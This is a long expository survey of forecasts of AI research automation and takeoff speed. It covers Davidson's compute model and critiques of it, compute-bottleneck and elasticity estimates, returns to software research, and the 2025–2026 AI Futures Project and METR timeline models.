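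Alexander tested the model by changing its settings on the web page. Most changes moved the date without removing the sharp acceleration near the end. The acceleration disappeared when he made additional researchers nearly useless, or when he let the tasks AI cannot do hold everything back. It also disappeared under the preset of cautious values, even after he restored both of those settings, so it does not depend on them alone. He thought the values needed to prevent it were out of line with most experience of real economies, but he conceded that a hundred million AI researchers would be an unusual case. He also thought the model's date for the wake-up, about 2034, looked far too late by the middle of 2023.

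### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter, who studied the model in detail and presented his criticisms to Davidson, accepted its central feedback loop but argued that real obstacles would slow each cycle.

The equation for effective compute leaves out the quality of the text and images that a model learns from. Kannegieter expected that quality to fall as AI-written text spread across the internet, authors won copyright cases, and publishers and unions withheld their material. Davidson agreed with the direction of this argument but thought AI-written text might one day be better training material than random web pages. He had already listed data in his summary as one of the things the model leaves out, and said the omission could make takeoff either slower or faster.

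A deeper objection concerns the starting assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020. Kannegieter argued that models built with those methods fail in unfamiliar situations, so no amount of scale would make them safe for work in which a single error is a disaster. He cited, among other evidence, a set of visual puzzles known as ARC, on which the best program had scored 31% by November 2023 while people averaged 84%. Davidson replied in 2023 that abstract reasoning might come with scale, but that new algorithms, such as ones for memory, might prove necessary and cause delays. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. This does not settle whether scale alone would have been enough, since developers also changed their methods in those years.

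Kannegieter also thought the model overstated the economic gains from automation. He imagined a trader who earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000. A program that brings in $140,000 and has no salary is more profitable, so the bank replaces the trader even though output falls. The formula assumes instead that AI matches human output on any task it automates. People who lose their jobs may also fail to find equally productive work. Davidson accepted that his assumptions about output were aggressive and unrealistic, but thought this made little difference to AI progress, which depends more on the share of output that people invest than on total output. Lower output would matter more if it delayed the wake-up itself.

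In a discussion of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson conceded that he had not modelled firms' incentives to invest in AI research and large training runs, which he called a significant omission. He was less worried about delays in moving displaced workers to new tasks. He expected these to matter more in an industry such as trucking than in AI research, where AI would probably take over parts of jobs instead of whole ones.

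Davidson's simulations don't include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that losing TSMC's factories there in an invasion would set hardware back by about 20 months. That delay is small compared with the range of dates in the model, but it would happen suddenly and affect every developer.

Kannegieter's argument about crowded research matters most for the lower bar. Davidson reduced the effect of extra researchers by raising their number to the power of 0.7, so doubling them increases useful work by about 62%. Kannegieter pointed to the economist Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning, and to an estimate of about 0.2 for research in general. Companies and countries racing for the same discovery repeat one another's work, and a boom attracts investors who cannot tell good projects from bad. Lowering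 the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 moved the model's best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

The effect is much larger once AI does the research. Davidson gave a rough example in which 20,000 good researchers double software every two years today, and each doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives. The same team would then need 200 years for a doubling. If 100 million AGIs take over, which is 5,000 times as many workers, they finish a doubling in about two weeks with no penalty for crowding. With an exponent of 0.7 they need about six months, and with an exponent of 0.1, in line with the lowest estimates, they need about 85 years.

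Davidson had several reasons for thinking the penalty should be milder for AI. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and newcomers are on average less able than the people already there. Both effects make extra spending look less productive, but copies of an AI do not get worse as their number grows. He had also based his growth rates on how fast the number of capable people could rise, which already allows for higher salaries. If a hundred million AI workers would get in one another's way, a developer can instead run far fewer copies at a much higher speed, which helps more when the penalty is heavier.

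One reader added that the penalty should not apply to an AI that writes code for existing researchers, because it makes each of them faster without adding more researchers. Kannegieter answered that researchers at rival companies would still be pursuing the same goals, however good the assistants were.

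## 2023 to 2025: does automating researchers speed up AI if computing power is scarce?

Cotra's example, in which ten years of work shrink to one, assumes that AI progress is limited by how much work researchers can do. A reader of her 2022 update argued that it is limited mostly by computing power, citing the record scores that teams had reached in competition mathematics (the MATH test) and academic knowledge (MMLU) with simple methods and massive compute. Even without human researchers in the process, the reader wrote, the available computers would still limit progress. On this view, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have raised the scores very little, because they would all have shared the same chips.

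The reader allowed that human labour does limit one narrow part of AI research, the work of improving the computers themselves through chip design and specialised code for very large training runs.

If the objection is right, AI could take over nearly all the work of AI researchers without much changing the date of transformative AI. Much of the writing on the lower bar since 2023 has been about whether the objection is right.

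### What a fixed remainder does to the total

The formula for shared work in Cotra's argument assumes that AI does its part instantly. If AI instead does a share f of the work s times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

If f is 90% and s is 10, a project that used to take 100 days takes 19, with 10 for the part AI cannot speed up and 9 for the part it can. That is 5.3 times faster. If s is unlimited, only the 10 days remain, so the project can run at most ten times faster. Cotra's tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do 90% of the work instantly, or 95% of it 19 times faster. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project, the project can run at most twice as fast.

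The formula treats the slow share as given, but researchers can change it. A team with plenty of thinking time and few chips can look for bugs before it starts a run, stop a run once it is clearly failing, or test an idea on a much smaller network. Whether AI labour can exceed the limit depends on how much these methods reduce the slow share.

### Trading thought for experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If companies use 1% more compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is 1. Above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of either with more of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and at zero they must be used in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

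The usual formula has the same form as the one Davidson used for automation in 2023:

Speed of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI do, both set to 1 at today's level. α is the weight on compute, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the second term shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and the speed approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ).

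Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson had earlier called a software-only singularity, would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and machinery in US manufacturing. Davidson reconstructed and answered the argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for Forethought, where he now works. The ceilings in this table are his and weight compute and labour equally. The other columns apply the same formula to finite amounts of labour.

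| Elasticity | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speedup between about 2 and 100 times. With the manufacturing figure, Cotra's field would still need at least 1.8 years to build an AI scientist, even with an unlimited supply of perfect researchers.

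The equal weights probably overstate labour's share. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of what leading companies spend on research. With α at two thirds, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 for a ρ of −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for a ρ of −0.2.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thought that figures from factories were weak evidence about AI research. The studies mostly cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also tend to measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods the elasticity is closer to 1, possibly because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. That takes human industries years, but Davidson thought that fast-thinking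 AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

Factory data also record what happens when a company hires more workers, but contain little evidence about what happens when it hires better ones. Eight AI researchers gave forecasters their guesses of how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones, and the median guess was six times. If that is even roughly right, smarter AI could bring large gains even after adding more AI has stopped helping.

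He also doubted the low ceilings. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited skilled labour, he thought a ceiling below 10 was implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. This puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which excludes nearly all the economic estimates. The argument depends on those intuitions, and he acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

For values of ρ in his preferred range, Davidson expected compute to matter little at first and a lot after about 100,000 times the labour. The table suggests it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is a third as fast at a ρ of −0.2 as at a ρ of zero, and with a million times the labour it is about a fortieth as fast.

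One commenter offered a stronger argument for a high elasticity. A lone researcher with all the chips of a large laboratory could use the manufacturing figure to predict that no amount of extra labour would ever make progress more than 5.7 times faster. By the same formula, a laboratory with the same chips and 1,000 times the labour would already be progressing 4.9 times as fast as the lone researcher, with only 17% left to gain. Yet the laboratory could apply the formula to itself and predict a further 5.7-fold gain, which contradicts the first prediction. The ratio of compute to labour in AI has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, a shortage of one should have nearly halted progress by now. Davidson found this persuasive for compute in general, but less so if the bottleneck is experiments close in size to the largest models.

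### Which experiments count

The answer depends on that distinction, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and better algorithms let them run an experiment of a given size with less of it. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on, say, a model the size of GPT-3. Both inputs then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck.

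Sceptics argue that a company improving its best model learns little from experiments on models the size of GPT-3. It needs experiments near the frontier, each perhaps using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. Better algorithms do not let it run more of these experiments, because it uses the savings to train a more capable model, and the experiments grow with that model.

Davidson objected that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen sharply over the previous ten years, because training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. Yet progress in algorithms had not slowed. This is fair evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck. But the number of researchers rose quickly over the same years, so the evidence also fits the possibility that it took more and more researchers to make up for the missing experiments.

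Researchers disagree about how much small experiments can show. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports University of Chicago research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, beats its predecessor by a larger margin as models grow, so a small trial understates its value. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, the error in balancing model size against training data may have gone uncorrected until the Chinchilla result of 2022 partly because finding it took many very large training runs.

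### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should shift strongly towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the slope of that relationship.

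The price of compute fell steeply over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. A frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is well within the margin of error of zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

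The two estimates point to opposite conclusions from the same companies, and the data cannot settle which is right:

- Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.
- This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. They warned that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed.
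- Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu reported similar results when they varied the method, except in one check, where a different way of calculating compute prices lowered their elasticity estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. An elasticity above 1 indicates substitutes, and one below 1 indicates complements. In their theory, software progress can accelerate on fixed chips when the elasticity is above 1 if returns to research are high enough. Below 1, it can accelerate only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers working at a constant rate would already be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

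### When software progress keeps itself going

Even a large speed-up can fade. In Davidson's 2023 model, software progress on fixed chips sustains itself only if each doubling of total research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. He estimated 1.25 doublings, on thin evidence. Eth and Davidson call this number r and collected better evidence for it in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

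Eth and Davidson work through a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r at 3, each takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 81 days in total, so r has to fall at some point as software approaches physical limits.

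Even in the case where progress fades, software doubles in efficiency five times in 300 days, making it about 32 times more efficient. Eth and Davidson thought this comparable to a year of recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined. That only matches the current pace, which is a problem for anyone who expects AI progress to become many times faster. But these gains would come from software alone, and a company that kept buying chips would add to them.

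Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research. The estimates below measure research by the number of papers or authors, except the estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
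| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | | Eth and Davidson |

The figure of 4 comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in typical algorithms by a 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson warned readers to be especially skeptical of it. They also expected efficiency figures to miss some progress, such as better fine-tuning and abilities that earlier systems lacked entirely. Accounting for this raised their best guess to between 1 and 4.

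Counting language papers leaves out useful research from other fields, such as the work on images that contributed much to how language models connect their layers. Ho and Whitfill thought the true r might therefore be higher than measured. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would mean that a given amount of progress took fewer doublings of effort.

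### Holding the chips fixed

These estimates all come from years in which compute grew quickly. If that growth caused much of the progress, then r for a fixed stock of chips is lower than estimated.

Eth and Davidson used their judgement to lower their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They argued that AI researchers could run smaller experiments and shift to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and tools. But they also noted that larger computers have kept making it possible to try new algorithms, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

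Ho and Whitfill calculated the reduction using an elasticity of 1, the most favourable value that Davidson considered likely, and giving compute two thirds of the weight. Doubling the amount of thinking then raises research output by only 26%. Doubling output therefore takes three doublings of thinking, which cuts the effective r to a third of the measured one. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the top of the range stays above 1.

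They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. With the same weights, these rates give an r of roughly 0.96 before the reduction and 0.32 after it.

Whether Ho and Whitfill's reduction applies depends on which experiments count. If a more efficient algorithm proportionally reduces the compute that useful experiments need, compute for experiments effectively grows along with AI labour, and no reduction is needed. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, compute is a fixed input, and an elasticity of substitution below 1 would make the reduction larger than they calculated.

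Time is another limit, because the largest models take months to train regardless of the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson expected this to delay an explosion without preventing it, since developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Shortening the runs leaves less of the efficiency gain for improving the model. A 30-fold gain could, for example, make a run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a better model. Ho and Whitfill were more concerned about time. They pointed out that the standard model allows nearly instant progress with enough researchers, whereas even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not finish in five minutes, because some discoveries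 depend on the results of earlier ones.

Davidson took these doubts into account when he gave a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a lower threshold and estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year.

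Ho and Whitfill concluded that more analysis of existing data would add little. They proposed experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover, or testing how often an algorithm that works in small training runs also works in large ones. But testing at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

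### What changes when companies keep buying chips

Holding hardware fixed tests whether software progress can sustain itself, but companies are expected to keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy with that buying included. It joins a compute-based forecast of AI to a model of economic growth, and investment in chips, research and factories responds to what AI can earn. Rapid expansion costs extra. As in Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over research tasks one after another as effective compute grows, and research also needs compute for experiments.

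*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE gives AGI in 2034 with its median settings, while Davidson's model gives 2040 with his own settings. A forecast can therefore include scarce compute for experiments and still give an early date, as long as the supply of compute keeps growing. The scarcity matters more for how far AI researchers bring the date forward. If compute grows fourfold a year and AI labour a hundredfold, compute for experiments becomes scarcer relative to labour each year, but the limit it sets on progress also rises.

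### A 2026 estimate with two conditions

The standard model assumes that enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. Ho and Whitfill remarked that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model that avoids this assumption and gives the newest estimate of r.

In Tadepalli's model, AI progress helps research through capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much of that work each chip can do. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly, but the research still has to wait for people to finish the rest. This is the case where f stays at 90%. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, which leaves less for each. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and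 the slower of the two limits the pace.

Tadepalli divided the yearly growth in AI efficiency by the yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies. The result, 1.07, is barely above the threshold and means that each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

Nobody has a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so the estimate for capability starts from time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon of leading models at a 50% success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software and assumed that research tasks vary in length as the tasks in METR's tests do. Under those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli took the elasticity between tasks, 0.61, from GATE. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, far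 above 1.

| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warned against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Its growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows most slowly, but happens in 85% of those in the fastest-growing fifth.

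This updates the earlier estimates of r but doesn't resolve the compute objection. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as separate bottlenecks. The return on efficiency also attributes all the gains to the companies' staff, although their compute was growing even faster in those years. If Ho and Whitfill's reduction to a third applies here, 1.07 becomes about 0.36, and the top of the range falls from 2.52 to 0.84.

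Another weakness of the efficiency figure is its main evidence, the falling amount of compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts a fall of about threefold a year but attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a much larger one. Small models then improve because the largest ones keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, that growth would have to come from better software, so part of the measured gain could disappear in the situation r is meant to describe. Excluding the transformer and its correct settings, the post puts gains from the core learning methods at less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. With staff more than doubling every year, that alone would give an r of about 0.3. The post's writer reports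 having no experience of training language models, and the 30% leaves out better data and the gains from letting models reason for longer, which would raise it.

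## 2025 and 2026: forecasts of automated coding and research themselves

Up to 2024, compute models such as Davidson's used estimates of the human brain's computation to forecast when AI research would be automated. By 2025, AI systems could do real programming work, and METR had measured their time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Several forecasters used these measurements to estimate directly when coding and AI research would be automated, and separately estimated how long AGI would take after that.

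### The superhuman coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company automates its coding, and then its research, during 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to lead author Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, uses the superhuman coder as its milestone. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would get the equivalent of 90,000 of its best engineers.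 The definition is much stricter about speed than Cotra's (2022) lower threshold, but it is also narrower, because it covers writing the code for experiments and not deciding which experiments to run.

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Horizons at 80% are roughly five times shorter than at 50%. The horizons METR measured had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

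Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough if METR timed the best engineers on real company work, which he translated into ten years on METR's actual scale. The table extrapolates from March 2025 to both estimates, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
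|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Their simulation then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies use better models internally than they sell.

The last column shows how much the date depends on whether the trend accelerates. An 80-fold difference in the required horizon moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if doublings get shorter. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many fit into 45 months, so the horizon passes any length by December 2028. Lifland gave this kind of acceleration a 45% chance, the same as steady growth. He reasoned partly that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going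 from one-day to two-day projects. He also pointed to the faster doublings since 2024, but noted that there were few data points.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a METR test in which people and AI improve the code of small machine learning projects. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, and the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. A fitted curve suggested that AI would reach 1.5, about the level of the best people, in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what would still separate such a system from a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each gap would take. Lifland's medians were:

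- 18 months for handling longer tasks
- 3 for much larger bodies of code
- 6 for working without tests that somebody else has written
- 1.4 for running several connected projects
- 1.7 for skills specific to frontier AI companies
- 6.9 for cost and speed
- 5.5 for anything missing from the list

These add up to about 42 months, or from the middle of 2026 to the beginning of 2030. Lifland's version of the model still gave 2028, because in it AI speeds up the research that closes the gaps.

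| Median year for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch (three professional forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmark method, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time horizon method, revised May 2025 | 2029 | | |
| Benchmark method, revised May 2025 | 2030 | | |

Lifland's own median for the arrival of superhuman coders was two or three years later than his models' because he expected the models to contain mistakes. They did contain a programming error that overstated how much AI would speed up progress before then. For example, if AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the model should have used a speed-up of about 1.9 at the halfway point, but it used about 3.1. The error made the median about nine months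 too early. A critic who reviewed the model in 2025 reported other mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of them but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced both methods with one model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it as a descendant of Cotra's and Davidson's models that drops the comparison with the human brain. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

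The calculation has these steps:

1. Take METR's time horizons and the rate at which they are growing.
2. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder.
3. Work out how much effective compute it takes to reach that horizon if the trend continues.
4. Simulate how fast effective compute grows, given the company's chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI.

METR's own extrapolation projects time horizons as a function of calendar time. If they are projected from effective compute instead, the forecast dates depend on how fast effective compute grows. Horizons then grow more slowly if chip production or investment cannot keep up, and faster if AI does more of the research.

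After coding, the model covers "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. An AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's is called a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it makes human researchers unnecessary. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the project's definition of AGI. The model covers general ability only roughly, because all its detail is about AI research.

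With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 for its predecessor. The project describes the new forecast as three to five years later, and attributes most of the change to better modeling of automation, especially smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated. New evidence since April contributed less. Forecasters who assume smaller early speed-ups will also expect AI research itself to be automated later.

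With Lifland's inputs, the model predicted an Automated Coder in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032, again to allow for unknown errors and because training data might run short. He gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Kokotajlo felt that it could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he mostly went with the model.

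Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI forecasts later throughout 2025. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035.

### The revisions of 2026

The forecast dates then moved closer again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030.

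Lifland explained to a reader why his forecast still differed from Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave June 2028. Kokotajlo put the doubling time of horizons at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, and switching to Lifland's figure moved the date to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thought an Automated Coder needed an 80% horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it needed 125 years. Switching to Lifland's requirement as well moved the date to December 2029, almost exactly the date from Lifland's own inputs.

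Going from one year to 125 years takes about seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take about two and a half years, but they take 14 months under the model's assumption that later doublings come faster. Part of the disagreement is about how to count work that many people do in parallel. If ten engineers finish a project in a year, its length could be counted as one year or ten.

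Another reader thought the milestone was too vague, since no company will ever have to choose between firing all its engineers and giving up AI. If Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether AI had reached it, they would have no way to settle the question. The AI Futures Project accepted that this was a weakness but had found no better definition.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons. By then its forecasters doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so an uplift of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling and 5 after two.

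Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The first row of the table shows this result, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
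| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. It depends more on the present uplift, which is hard to estimate. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at 4.

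Another method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level it might reach with an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without calculating where they led. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods while knowing roughly what date they expected. They acknowledged that this could have influenced them. Scott Alexander had raised the same suspicion about Davidson's forecast of 2043.

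The project also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. If progress continued at 75% of that speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Overall, the forecasters' dates moved only slightly earlier in August. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, used the model to get a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He lowered it to 60%, partly because AI systems' unreliability might come to limit their usefulness.

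### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, and one of them can outweigh the rest. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, changing how quickly later doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model has eight inputs and does not use time horizons.

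It starts from f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. It rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, getting ever closer to 100% without reaching it. Research output follows this formula:

Research output = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, who concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with more labour and more compute. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1 in this model, which makes the compute bottleneck milder than in the AI Futures Model. Research output improves the algorithms, and each improvement is harder than the last.

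The middle values of Kwa's ranges give a rough timeline. If f starts at 37.5%, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks must rise from 0.6 to 99 for f to reach 99%. The ratio rises 2.7-fold each time effective compute grows about 17-fold, so reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa put algorithmic improvement at fivefold a year and compute growth at 2.6-fold, which together raise effective compute 13-fold a year. At that pace, f reaches 99% in the second half of 2031. The full model gives 2032, presumably because growth in chips and staff slows in it after 2029.

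The middle values also imply that AI speeds up research less than its share of the work suggests. When AI does 99% of the tasks, human labour becomes a hundred times more productive, but with α at about 0.2, research output rises only about 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in output comes from extra chips. Kwa found that changing the weight on labour hardly affected the date. Slower automation for a given gain in compute, or a steeper rise in the difficulty of research, delayed it most.

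Kwa thought that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. He chose some cautious assumptions on purpose, including that the time-horizon trend doesn't accelerate and that AI never does everything. But the inputs are, in his words, "basically educated guesses", and the model took about 15 hours to build and write up. He also doubted that it could be tested on past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

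### Cotra's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

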